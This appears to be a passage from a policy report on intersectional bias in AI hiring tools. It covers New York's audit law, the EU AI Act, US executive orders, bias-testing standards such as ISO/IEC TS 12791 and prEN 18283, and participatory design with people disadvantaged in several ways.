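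Other audits used no data from real applicants. The rules allow invented "test data" if an employer has too few real records, and 16 percent of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor produced the scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't favor any group, so the tool was almost certain to appear fair.

Nothing comparable to the *Gender Shades* retest exists for the audits under this law. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023. Of these, 13 had a successor in 2024, but some successors appeared to reuse the earlier data, and the reports seldom made clear whether the software had changed. A higher ratio in the second year could therefore mean a fairer tool, different applicants or a different choice of records. The law has made some gaps public, but there is no good evidence that publishing them narrowed any.

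### Enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the review, reports that three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Department staff had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

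The department accepted most of the recommendations, including written procedures, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. These changes would make the existing rules harder to ignore, but would not add disability or age to the audits, set a minimum ratio or remove the employer's discretion over whether the law applies.

Late in 2026, the law was still in force and the department had become more assertive. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. Stronger enforcement could finally produce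 enough audits for a proper comparison over time.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. Article 10 requires the provider, usually the company that makes the system, to examine its training and testing data for biases that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used.

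These duties go further than New York's in some ways. They apply to the maker of the software, can cover disability and age, and require the maker to act on what it finds. But Article 10 doesn't mention combined groups, prescribe a measure or set a threshold. It leaves such details largely to technical standards, including a European one on bias that is still to come. The public also sees less than under New York's law. Makers of hiring software generally assess their own compliance, and they give the employer results for particular groups where appropriate but don't have to publish them.

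These duties do not yet apply to hiring software. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to hiring and the other uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The same amendment changed the rules on using sensitive data to look for bias. EU data protection law generally restricts the use of information about race, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, so a company can compare women with men fairly easily, but it needs a special justification to compare Black women with white women or disabled women with other women. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards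 such as limited access and deletion afterwards. The amendment extended this permission to organizations that use those systems and to the makers and users of other AI, still only when strictly necessary. This removes a legal obstacle to testing combined groups, but it doesn't oblige anyone to collect the data, and people may have good reasons not to give an employer a record of their ethnicity or illness.

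### Combined discrimination in EU law

Because Article 10 refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits, its reach depends partly on whether EU law recognizes discrimination against a combined group. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice gave a discouraging answer in Parris v Trinity College Dublin. David Parris, a gay lecturer, wanted his partner to receive a survivor's pension, but his scheme paid one only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognize same-sex partnerships until 2011, when Parris was 64, so no gay man of his age could have met the condition.

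The court found no unlawful discrimination based on sexual orientation or age. It then held that combining the two grounds could not create a new category of discrimination when it had found none on either ground alone. The St. Louis court had reasoned in much the same way about Emma DeGraffenreid and her colleagues forty years earlier.

EU legislators have since recognized intersectional discrimination in particular areas. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 defines it as discrimination based on sex together with another protected ground, such as race, disability or age, and includes it in the ban on unequal pay. Member states had until June 2026 to put this into national law. A 2024 directive on violence against women also takes intersectional discrimination into account, chiefly in the support it requires for victims. Neither directive covers job applicants rejected by software. The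 pay directive also does not require employers to collect data on any protected ground other than sex, so a Black woman may lack the figures she needs to prove that her pay is discriminatory.

### Feminist criticism and the case for general duties

The legal scholar Raphaële Xenidis argued in *Tuning EU Equality Law to Algorithmic Discrimination* (2020) that predictive software is likely to produce intersectional discrimination, because it sorts people by many characteristics at once, while EU equality law mostly considers one ground at a time. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, did not resolve this mismatch. It mentions gender equality among the principles in its preamble and in an article on voluntary codes of conduct. That article also encourages diverse development teams and the participation of affected people, but the Act's binding duties on data mention none of these.

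On the narrow reading of intersectionality, the remedy would be to amend Article 10 so that providers must test relevant combined groups and explain which ones they left out. The broad reading calls for changes elsewhere in the Act. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones such as lenders, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, but most private employers are exempt. A feminist amendment could include them, give workers a say in the assessment and require employers to consider whether to use the software at all.

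The opposing argument is that a law for 27 countries and many kinds of AI should state a general duty without naming groups. The categories that matter in Swedish hiring may differ from those in Spanish credit scoring, and any list will leave somebody out, as New York's left out disabled people. A list of every combination would be impractically long. Companies would also have to collect a lot of sensitive information to comply.

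These are good objections to a fixed list, but New York's experience suggests a risk in letting companies choose the groups themselves. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the categories the law required, even though auditors were free to add age. Companies in Europe may likewise choose the easiest groups, usually women and men. Requiring them to justify their choice in writing would avoid a fixed list and still give regulators something to check.

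### The US order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology and lists intersectionality among the concepts that bring this ideology into AI, alongside critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order doesn't define intersectionality or distinguish between testing a system on Black women and training it to express a political view.

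The government's stated reason is accuracy. According to the order, developers have distorted their models' answers to achieve preferred social outcomes. Its main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American founders. Federal agencies may therefore buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order says the government does not generally want to regulate private AI, and it relies on the government's power as a customer.

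In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. They must write the two principles into contracts for language models and obtain basic documentation from vendors, such as a summary of the model and its acceptable use policy. They must also give users a way to report output that violates the principles. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same week as the order, had recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

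Critics reply that the order imposes an ideology in the name of neutrality. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, argued that it gives companies a financial reason to avoid any output that would upset the administration. The order's vague terms add to that pressure, since a vendor can't be sure which answers about race or sex an official will consider neutral.

The government has a point about distortion, since developers' efforts to remove bias may be why several recent models favored Black candidates or women in hiring tests. But researchers found this pattern by comparing results across race and sex. A vendor that stopped making such comparisons for fear of seeming "woke" could not tell whether its model discriminated against white men either.

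A separate change in federal policy matters more for hiring audits. American law has long allowed claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason, whether or not anyone intended it. The impact ratio comes from this area of law. In April 2025, another executive order directed agencies to give such cases low priority, on the grounds that the doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforce by race instead of judging people on merit. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), published on the news site Auton AI News, reports that the federal government went further in a June 2026 memo, arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII of the Civil Rights Act.

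Defenders of the doctrine answer that software can exclude people without anyone intending it, as the layoff rule at General Motors did. Congress also wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. But Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish their ratios, and its drafters relied partly on the risk of federal action to deter bad ones. With federal agencies stepping back from enforcement, employers' legal risk now comes mainly from private lawsuits and from state and city anti-discrimination law.

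## What do technical standards say about combined disadvantage, and who writes them?

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of hiring software to look for bias, and companies will probably turn to a technical standard to learn how. Standards start out voluntary, but a law can make them binding by referring to them, as Canada's federal regulations do more than 1,500 times. The AI Act gives them weaker force. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard for a particular legal duty, checks the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It then becomes a harmonised standard, and regulators presume that a company that follows it has met the duty. A company may use another method, but must then show that it is good enough.

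Article 10 leaves open which groups to compare and how large a gap is acceptable, so the people who write such a standard can decide what "biased" means in practice. Davis and Schmidt (2025) argue in *Standardised bias?* that the Act leaves these difficult value judgements to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. If the standard required only single-category tests, a tool that passed them but rejected most Black women would meet the standard, and regulators would presume its maker had done enough to look for bias.

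### How a European standard is made

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies, such as Germany's DIN. They send experts, typically volunteers, to technical committees. The committee for AI is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). A working group writes a draft, whose number begins with "prEN" until it becomes a European standard. The draft then goes to public enquiry. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment, and that 17 partner or liaison organizations in JTC 21 may also comment. Under CENELEC's rules, recognized organizations representing groups such as consumers and workers can also submit an opinion, but only the national members vote.

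Until recently, the committee would normally work through the comments and then hold a second, formal vote. Because the AI standards were running late, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that an AI draft that passes its enquiry can go straight to publication. The committee will then deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They called this exceptional and temporary, but CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* makes much the same route the default for European standards in general, as part of reforms that begin in late 2026. A formal vote will take place only if the committee agrees to technical changes after the enquiry.

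The enquiry vote is very important to anyone who wants to change a draft standard. The quality management standard for the AI Act, prEN 18286, failed its enquiry in January 2026, both on the number of countries in favor and on the share of population they represented. The committee then reviewed all 1,288 comments. If the draft had passed, the committee could have left the comments for a later edition. A women's organization that finds a serious gap in a draft therefore needs either to persuade national standards bodies to vote against it or to reach the working group before the enquiry starts.

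### Four documents on bias

Four documents deal directly with bias in AI. IEEE, an international association of engineers, published IEEE 7003-2024 (IEEE, 2025) in January 2025 and offers it for free. Two more come from ISO and IEC, worldwide standards bodies that work together on AI. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), known as TR 24027, is a technical report, which gives information and advice but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), known as TS 12791, builds on that report and does set requirements. The fourth, prEN 18283, is a draft European standard that the European Commission requested for the AI Act.

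| Document | Who decides which bias is unwanted | Combined groups | Affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7003-2024 | The organization, which records its reasoning in a bias profile | Not in IEEE's summary | The organization identifies them as stakeholders |
| TR 24027 | Whoever sets the system's objectives | Advice to consider them in evaluation | Advice on identifying stakeholders |
| TS 12791 | The organization, drawing on sources that can include the law | Can count as at-risk groups | The organization must identify them, but consultation is mostly optional |
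| prEN 18283 (draft) | The provider and deployer, within the AI Act | Not in the published scope | Not in the published scope |

CEN and CENELEC have also adopted ISO/IEC TS 12791 as a European technical specification, but it isn't a harmonised standard. The European edition was approved in October 2024 and is initially valid for three years. After two years, the members must consider whether to turn it into a full European standard.

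### Unwanted by whom?

Engineers use "bias" more neutrally than most people do. The ISO/IEC report defines it as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups, and uses "unfairness" for harmful effects on society. A program that sorts loan applicants has to treat some of them differently, because treating every subgroup equally would, according to the report, mean giving everyone the same label. Unwanted bias is therefore bias that was not intended as part of the system's objectives.

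This definition allows some measures that feminists support, such as the report's example of a hiring system that deliberately favors one gender to make up for its past underrepresentation in a profession. But much also depends on who writes the objectives. A landlord may want a screening service to mark down anyone with an arrest record. The resulting difference between Black and white tenants would be a side effect of the landlord's request, and the landlord and tenants could disagree about whether it was unwanted.

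IEEE 7003 makes a similar distinction. Its working group describes the aim as optimizing "productive bias" and reducing harmful bias that contributes to systemic inequality. Its main tool is the bias profile, a record of a team's decisions about bias and the reasons for them, which the team updates throughout the system's life. The team identifies the people who influence the system and those it affects, sets criteria for choosing test data, and states the conditions for which it designed and tested the system. Stating these conditions could help combined groups, because a company that had tested its software on very few darker-skinned women would have to consider whether the software was suitable for them.

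The standard doesn't set a numerical threshold. A team could record an error rate of 20 percent for darker-skinned women, explain why it found this acceptable, and go ahead. The profile would still let an auditor see what the team knew and when, but it helps outsiders only if the company has to show it to them.

### Combined groups in the ISO/IEC specification

In technical standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "can" a possibility. The final draft of TS 12791, which ISO and IEC members voted on in 2024, mentions combined groups in two places, and the verbs used there determine how much a developer has to do about them.

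The first mention is in the definition of an "at-risk group", a set of people whom unwanted bias can harm. According to a note, such groups "can also emerge from intersections of groups". Black women, for example, may be at risk even if women and Black people in general are not, but the note doesn't require developers to list them. The second mention is in a "shall" requirement. Developers must document how well each data source covers the relevant subgroups, including "intersectional sub-groups", but only "where appropriate for the use case". This requirement concerns who is in the data, and a system can treat people badly even when they are well represented there.

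The specification becomes much more demanding once a developer has named a combined group as at risk. The developer must then:

- measure the quality of the data for that group
- compare how accurate the system's results are for that group and for others
- test unusual inputs from the group, to see whether the system copes with them less well

If the records don't state who belongs to the group but the developer can infer it from the available data, the developer must add that information for testing. The draft gives the example of a credit-rating system that doesn't use gender to make predictions but stores it separately for bias tests. To test Black women's results, the developer would need both sex and race.

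These requirements could lead to a better test of combined groups than New York's law does, because they can cover disability and age and also apply to the training data. But that depends on which groups developers choose at the start. The draft requires developers to consider at-risk groups and document risks, but does not explicitly require them to explain why they left out a particular combination.

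Developers also set their own limits. They must decide before testing how much error they will tolerate, set numerical limits on the system's outputs and justify them in writing. This prevents a company from moving the limit after seeing a bad result. But the draft requires only "appropriate" limits. A company that had set a 25 percent limit in advance and justified it in writing could have argued that even Microsoft's 2017 error rate for darker-skinned women, 20.8 percent, was acceptable. It would still have had to tell the relevant stakeholders that the rate differed between groups and explain why, which might have been a stronger incentive than the limit.

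Accuracy is also a poor measure when the records are unfair, because a tool can predict managers' unfair ratings equally well for every combined group. The draft partly addresses this by asking developers to consider the effects of using a label, such as a manager's rating, in place of something nobody can observe directly, such as ability.

One of the draft's optional techniques is to train a model both to reduce errors and to increase the average impact ratio across groups, but that average could hide a problem. In the earlier hiring example, the ratios for white men, white women and Black men were all 1, and Black women's was 0.70. The average, 0.925, looks good even though Black women's ratio fails the four-fifths rule. The draft also recommends looking at each group's figures separately, but a developer who used only the average could easily miss this.

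### A duty to consult?

TS 12791 requires developers to identify stakeholders throughout a system's development. Organizations that operate a system must also consider the people it makes decisions about. The standard lists focus groups and other "participatory engagement exercises" with affected communities among the ways to test a system, along with independent audits and bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults. A company could therefore choose an audit and test its system without speaking to any rejected applicants.

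One sentence in the draft goes further by requiring an organization to declare which stakeholders took part in decisions about a system's limits, and requiring those stakeholders to state whether they are satisfied with how it operates. This is the closest the specification comes to participatory design. But the organization chooses who takes part, so a company could comply by inviting only its own managers and a friendly customer. The draft also doesn't require any response if the stakeholders are dissatisfied.

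Some of the draft's recommendations fit the broad reading of intersectionality well. It recommends that data suppliers disclose relevant facts about the working conditions of the people who label data, where they did the work, and their overall demographics, while protecting their privacy. An auditor could use this to check Kong's suggestion that working conditions help to explain why collections of faces contained so few darker-skinned women. The draft also recommends that organizations consider offering redress to people whom a system has harmed. A company can follow the specification without doing either, because both are recommendations rather than requirements.

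### The draft European standard

Work on prEN 18283 began in November 2024. Experts spent three days on it at a workshop in Delft in January 2026, and the working group circulated a draft in March. The plan in February was to send the text to the Commission by June 15 and then open the public enquiry, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce for the committee. DIN now offers an English draft dated November 2026, so the enquiry has probably begun. If it opened in November, the 12-week enquiry would end in early 2027, several months before the AI Act's duties for hiring software begin.

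DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) covers the assessment and treatment of bias, including any bias that the system's provider and deployer (the organization that uses the system) do not want "according to their specification". The standard covers both bias in data and bias that results from the algorithm's design.

A feminist reader would object that this definition leaves out the people a system judges. The airport body scanner that Costanza-Chock described was probably working to its specification when it flagged a trans traveler's body. The Dutch tax authority used national origin to score childcare benefit claims, presumably by design. In both cases the harm followed from the specification, so checking the system against it would not have revealed the harm.

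A drafter could reply that a standard needs something definite to test against, and that a specification is a document an auditor can read. The drafter could add that every system that sorts people treats them differently, so somebody has to say which differences serve its purpose, and that the word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias. The strongest reply is that the scope places all of this "in the context of the AI Act". The Act requires providers to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and a company can't make race discrimination lawful by writing it into a specification.

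The last reply works well for discrimination on a single ground but less well for combined groups, because EU legislation recognizes intersectional discrimination only in certain areas, which don't include rejecting job applicants by software. The law may therefore give the least help to the people who most need it to limit what a provider can specify. The committee could reduce this problem by requiring providers to consider bias that affected people or equality bodies identify, even if the specification doesn't mention it. The scope doesn't rule this out, and the full standard may contain stronger requirements than its summary.

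### Standards for women and men

Standards bodies have paid attention to gender for longer than to AI. In 2019, the UN Economic Commission for Europe opened for signature a declaration in which standards bodies promise to make their standards, and the way they write them, more responsive to gender. ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC signed that May, and the declaration had 81 signatories by February 2023. A gender-responsive standard accounts for differences in bodies and social roles so that women and men benefit equally from it. For example, a standard for protective masks should ensure that they fit women's faces too.

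ISO and IEC surveyed the leaders of their technical committees in 2020. Only a quarter of committees reported considering gender in their work, and 13 percent reported including requirements specific to one sex in their standards. ISO reports that there were 356 respondents and that 79 percent of the committees that had not considered gender thought it irrelevant to their sector. Some may have been right, since the survey covered every field in which the two bodies work, but committees that have never looked for differences are unlikely to know whether any exist.

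Under ISO/IEC's guidance, *Gender Responsive Standards*, committees should assume that gender matters for any product that people will use or be affected by, and then work out how much. The guidance lists voice recognition software among the products that need "significant action". It is voluntary, although ISO and IEC strongly recommend it for all standards that involve people.

The guidance says that comparing women with men can mislead. It gives the example of smoking, where men smoke more than women on average but poor women smoke more than rich men. It adds that average heights vary between ethnic groups, so data on women and men may need to be divided further. But on the form they fill in, committees report only whether they have enough data divided by sex. A committee writing a standard for facial analysis software could have answered yes using Microsoft's 2017 results for women and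 men, without learning that the error rate for darker-skinned women was twelve times that for lighter-skinned women.

### The seven steps of CEN and CENELEC

In 2024, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published their own brochure, *How to be gender-responsive in standardization*. A box headed "intersectional approach" explains that age, ethnic background and other characteristics may interact with gender. Its example is menopause, which depends on both age and sex. The box adds that women from less represented ethnic backgrounds may face particular obstacles to joining a committee.

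The brochure then gives committees seven steps:

1. Assess whether the group has the range of knowledge and interests it needs.
2. Bring in more women.
3. Recognize that a gender-balanced group may still lack expertise on gender.
4. Run meetings so that everyone can take part equally.
5. Consider physical and social differences between women and men.
6. Assume that a standard that affects people has implications for gender.
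7. Use representative data, divided by sex where possible, and look for other knowledge where data are missing.

The seven steps include no instruction to examine a combined group. An expert determined to do so could find some support in the sixth, which includes a question about "diverse men, women, boys, and girls", and the seventh, which suggests using people's lived experience to fill gaps in the data. Otherwise, only the box supports the claim to an intersectional approach. CEN-CENELEC's *Designing Standards for all* (2026), a set of training slides for committee officers, lists the intersectional approach as a feature of the brochure, but its short version of the steps leaves out both the question and the suggestion.

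The third step is better than much advice on diversity. About a third of ISO's technical committee members were women in 2020, and ISO found that having reasonable numbers of women, particularly in committee management, didn't always lead to gender-responsive standards. The same reasoning applies to people who face combined disadvantage, because the women most able to join a committee are likely to be engineers whose employers give them the time, and they may know little about how a benefits system treats a disabled migrant.

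### Do standards protect men better?

The brochure states as fact that standards don't protect women as well as they benefit men. Its source is a Canadian study, *When One Size Does Not Protect All*, which the Standards Council of Canada published in 2020. The study compared countries' involvement in standardization with their rates of death from unintentional injuries, using data from almost 100 countries. Countries that were more involved had lower death rates among men, even after the researchers adjusted for national wealth and education. The researchers found no significant relationship for women.

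This result fits the idea that committees often design for a male body, but doesn't prove it. Countries that are active in standardization may also have better labor inspectors or emergency services, and controlling for wealth and education removes only some of these differences. The result was statistically significant for men and not for women, but the difference between the two could still be due to chance. Men are also more likely than women to die from unintentional injuries, partly because they do more of the dangerous jobs, so safety standards could prevent more deaths among men even if every standard fitted women perfectly.

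The slides give more direct evidence of how a standard can leave women out. A European standard on handling machinery bases its recommended heights for lifting and placing loads on measurements of adult men in the US Army taken between 1960 and 1980. A standard for testing the insulation of clothing allows dummies of many sizes but doesn't consider different body shapes, and manufacturers prefer a male shape because it makes their results easier to compare. The slides show the faulty assumption in these cases but give no figures on how many women it harmed.

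Neither the study nor the slides divide women into smaller groups, so they provide no evidence on combined disadvantage. They also concern physical products, but the data used in AI can cause a similar problem. Measurements of soldiers and a collection of mostly light-skinned faces can both make one kind of person the norm without anyone intending it.

### Opening the AI committees

JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness publishes a newsletter about the committee's work and how outsiders can take part. The committee surveyed its participants in spring 2025. Of the 195 people eligible, 146 replied, but the committee can't guarantee that they are representative.

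CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the European Trade Union Confederation contributed to prEN 18228, the standard on AI risk management. The confederation also used a five-week consultation on the March 2026 draft of prEN 18283 to propose more guidance on reducing bias. The risk management draft covers risks to fundamental rights and explicitly addresses the needs of vulnerable people, both of which a union would want. But the committee's drafts are confidential, so an outsider can't easily tell which proposals came from the unions or which ones the committee accepted. The record is therefore only weak evidence that unions changed the text, though it is good evidence that they gained access to the process.

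Davis and Schmidt report that the Commission, in its revised draft request of January 2025, also told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection. Equality bodies, the public agencies that help people who suffer discrimination, would be an obvious source. They see complaints from people whose cases fit no single category, and could tell a committee which combinations of disadvantage occur in practice.

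Meanwhile, the pressure to finish has made it harder for newcomers to influence the text. The November 2025 issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes measures that give drafting work to small groups of experts who are already active. CEN and CENELEC also temporarily stopped registering new AI projects that don't directly serve the Commission's request, so a separate European standard on testing combined groups would probably have to wait. The newsletter's next issue (2025) adds that the Commission will check each requested standard before its enquiry. This should catch conflicts with the law earlier, but a committee may be reluctant to rewrite a text that the Commission has already examined.

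Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Until a standard is published, companies would have to interpret the law themselves, and small ones might do it badly. But a small group of experienced insiders is likely to share assumptions, and if comments made during the enquiry can be deferred to the next edition, assumptions discovered at that stage may remain in the published standard.

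### What feminists propose

Queer in AI, an organization of LGBTQ+ researchers, proposed a fuller alternative in *Rebuilding Trust*, its 2021 submission on AI risk management. The group argued that a trustworthy framework must combine feminist participatory design, which doesn't exploit participants, with rigorous, continuing tests by outsiders. It wanted the framework's aims to include justice and a shift of power toward disadvantaged people, alongside transparency, fairness and accountability. It also called for funding for grassroots organizations, since people can't contribute much to a long technical process without pay.

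These aims are too general to serve as clauses in a standard, but a committee could act on them by changing the existing texts in specific ways:

| Existing text | A possible feminist revision |
|---|---|
| TS 12791 has developers document data on combined groups where appropriate | Developers list the combined groups they considered and give reasons for leaving others out |
| Stakeholders state whether they are satisfied | The organization includes people the system judges, pays them, and answers their objections in writing |
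| Data suppliers should disclose the working conditions of labelers | Data suppliers must disclose them |
| The scope of prEN 18283 includes bias that the provider and deployer don't want | It also includes bias that affected people or equality bodies identify |

An auditor could check compliance with each of these revisions without deciding what a perfectly fair system would look like. The revisions would add costs, particularly for small companies. The first could also produce long lists of standard excuses, so it would work best if developers had to give evidence for their choices, such as complaints, earlier audits or what is known about discrimination in the field.

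Queer in AI asked whether systems should record gender or sexuality at all. TS 12791 tells developers to add missing information about at-risk groups for testing if they can work it out from the data. Read literally, this could require a developer who listed gay men as an at-risk group to label people as gay. Those labels could be wrong, and in a country that punishes homosexuality they would be dangerous. A feminist standard would therefore need an exception for such cases, in line with the limit on data collection that Mirsch and colleagues propose. Developers could test with volunteers or invented cases instead, but they would learn less about what happens to real users.

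### Do standards bodies have the right to decide?

Davis and Schmidt describe a dilemma for CEN and CENELEC. If they decide for themselves what counts as unacceptable bias, they arguably lack legitimacy, because nobody elected them. If they seek agreement among companies, unions and civil society, they may never reach it, since even specialists disagree about how to detect and reduce bias. A standard may then be too vague to help anyone, or too rigid for the many uses of AI. Davis and Schmidt think the existing ISO/IEC specification avoids the disagreement instead of resolving it. The specification refers to "appropriate" limits without defining them, which seems to confirm their view.

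The objection also applies to feminist proposals. If a committee of engineers has no right to decide whether a 20-point gap is acceptable, it isn't obvious that a committee of activists does. More diverse membership makes a committee better informed but doesn't give it a public mandate.

Doing without standards would not solve the problem, because somebody would still have to interpret Article 10. Each company would make the same choices alone, usually in private. Courts could correct some of those choices, but only years later and only if a rejected applicant managed to sue. Davis and Schmidt concede that criticizing the lawmakers' decision is easier than finding a better one.

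Elected lawmakers could sensibly decide whom a test must protect and how large a gap is too large, while standards bodies decide how to measure the gap. A standard could specify, for example, how to calculate the margin of error for a group of 17 people or how to report missing data. But the boundary isn't always clear. New York's 2 percent rule looked like a technical solution to small samples, and it allowed auditors to leave Native American women out of the impact ratios. Committees therefore need people from such groups even when they discuss statistics, and lawmakers need to check how a technical rule affects the smallest groups before giving it legal force.

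## What does designing with people disadvantaged in several ways involve?

*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces participatory design to Scandinavia in the late 1970s, when trade unions worked with researchers to influence how employers computerized factories and offices. Those workers already had unions to speak for them, but people who are disadvantaged in several ways often have no such organization. A disabled migrant, for example, might belong to a migrants' association that rarely discusses disability, and might not speak the language in which the local disability group holds its meetings. Designers who want to work with her have to make a series of choices, from whom to invite to what they tell people afterwards, and any of these choices can exclude her or lead her to drop out.

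### Degrees of power

A project can invite people to take part and still give them no say in its decisions. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power they give participants. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal program to rebuild poor neighborhoods, and drew her examples from it and similar programs.

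| Rung | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the program |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the seats where people make decisions |
| 6. Partnership | Residents negotiate with officials |
| 5. Placation | A few hand-picked residents sit on a board that can outvote them |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions without promising to act on them |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell residents what will happen |
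| 2. Therapy | Officials treat residents' complaints as a personal failing to cure |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use a residents' committee to win support for their own plan |

Arnstein regarded only the top three rungs of her ladder as real power. She also conceded that the ladder treats "have-nots" as a single bloc, though they differ among themselves. If homeowning men ran a neighborhood board, that would count as citizen control, but a single mother in public housing might have no more say than she had under the city's officials. Anyone taking an intersectional approach therefore has to ask which residents hold power as well as how much they hold.

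*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) condenses Arnstein's ladder and related theories into four modes of participation. Designers can consult people, include them in discussions of fixed options, collaborate with them on new options, or let them own the project. The researchers examined 80 papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them. Most projects only consulted people.

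| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model itself, such as its features or cut-offs | 8 |
| Take part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

The sample contains only published research, so it may not describe what companies do in private. The figure is also zero partly because, when participants reject AI at the outset, there is no AI system to write a paper about.

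### Choosing whom to involve

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. One researcher admitted that the team had started with people it could easily contact, which left out the people it hoped to benefit. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) observe in *Power to the People?* that those left out are typically the worst off, such as people who read poorly, have no time to look for such opportunities or don't belong to the right networks. These obstacles add up, because an invitation reaches people the organizers' contacts know, those of them who are comfortable with forms reply, and those who can also get an afternoon off turn up. The better-placed members of a group are more likely to get through each stage, like the people nearest the ceiling in Crenshaw's basement analogy.

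People who recruit participants for AI projects also tend to look for the system's users. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, studied recruitment in 37 AI projects and interviewed five researchers. The projects mostly recruited people who would use the system or produce data for it. For a hiring tool, that would mean recruiters and data labelers, but not the applicants whom the tool rejects. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who run participatory projects and also found that people whom a system affects indirectly are harder to engage. One interviewee said, "We're nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development."

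Quotas for single categories can leave out people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, just as single-category tests can overlook them. A team that wants ten participants, half of them women and half of them migrants, could meet both targets by recruiting five women who are citizens and five men who are migrants, without including any migrant women. An intersectional recruiter would start with complaints and other evidence of whom similar systems have harmed, list the combined groups that appear there, and keep recruiting until people from those groups have joined.

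Designing with people disadvantaged in several ways can be difficult, as Munarini (2025) describes in *When no one shows up (at first)*. Munarini, a researcher at the University of Pisa, invited young people who might face discrimination in hiring to a workshop on what would make an AI hiring tool equitable. A youth organization helped find a free venue and advertise the workshop on LinkedIn and Instagram. The registration form asked about gender, race, migration, disability and class so that Munarini could mix people in small groups. Ten people registered, but only one person was there at the starting time. Three more, two of them unregistered, arrived over the next forty minutes, so at least eight of the ten who registered never came.

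Munarini had not asked for names or email addresses, for fear of putting off people who worry about surveillance, and so couldn't send reminders. Nobody received any pay. The workshop also wasn't part of a larger event, unlike the others in the series, which drew 14 and 11 people. Munarini recommends attaching workshops to larger events. This would probably raise attendance, but the added participants would be people who already go to such events, which could make the selection problem worse.

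The four people who came to the workshop varied in gender identity, profession and country, and Munarini reports that they had a richer conversation than a big group would have allowed. One of them later helped run another session. A small workshop can be worth holding, but LinkedIn is a poor way to reach people such as night-time office cleaners, and the discussion could not make up for their absence.

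### Building trust through organizations

All five researchers in the study by Kim and colleagues relied heavily on personal contacts to find partners. Approaching strangers often failed. One interviewee said a colleague had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting a successful collaboration. Some organizations are busy, and others have reason to distrust researchers. One interviewee said researchers always have to contend with the harm their university has done to a community.

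Most projects therefore go through an organization that people already trust. It can vouch for the designers and introduce them to its members, but it can also limit whom they meet. The interviewees looked for partners with enough staff to collaborate, which favors well-funded organizations. A women's organization may know little about the problems of migrant women, just as the domestic violence services Crenshaw studied often failed women of color. Designers can reduce this risk by approaching several organizations, including small ones run by the people they want to work with, and by asking each whom it struggles to reach. The search is easier when a suitable group already exists. For example, activists who were already recording killings of women helped to design AI tools for that work.

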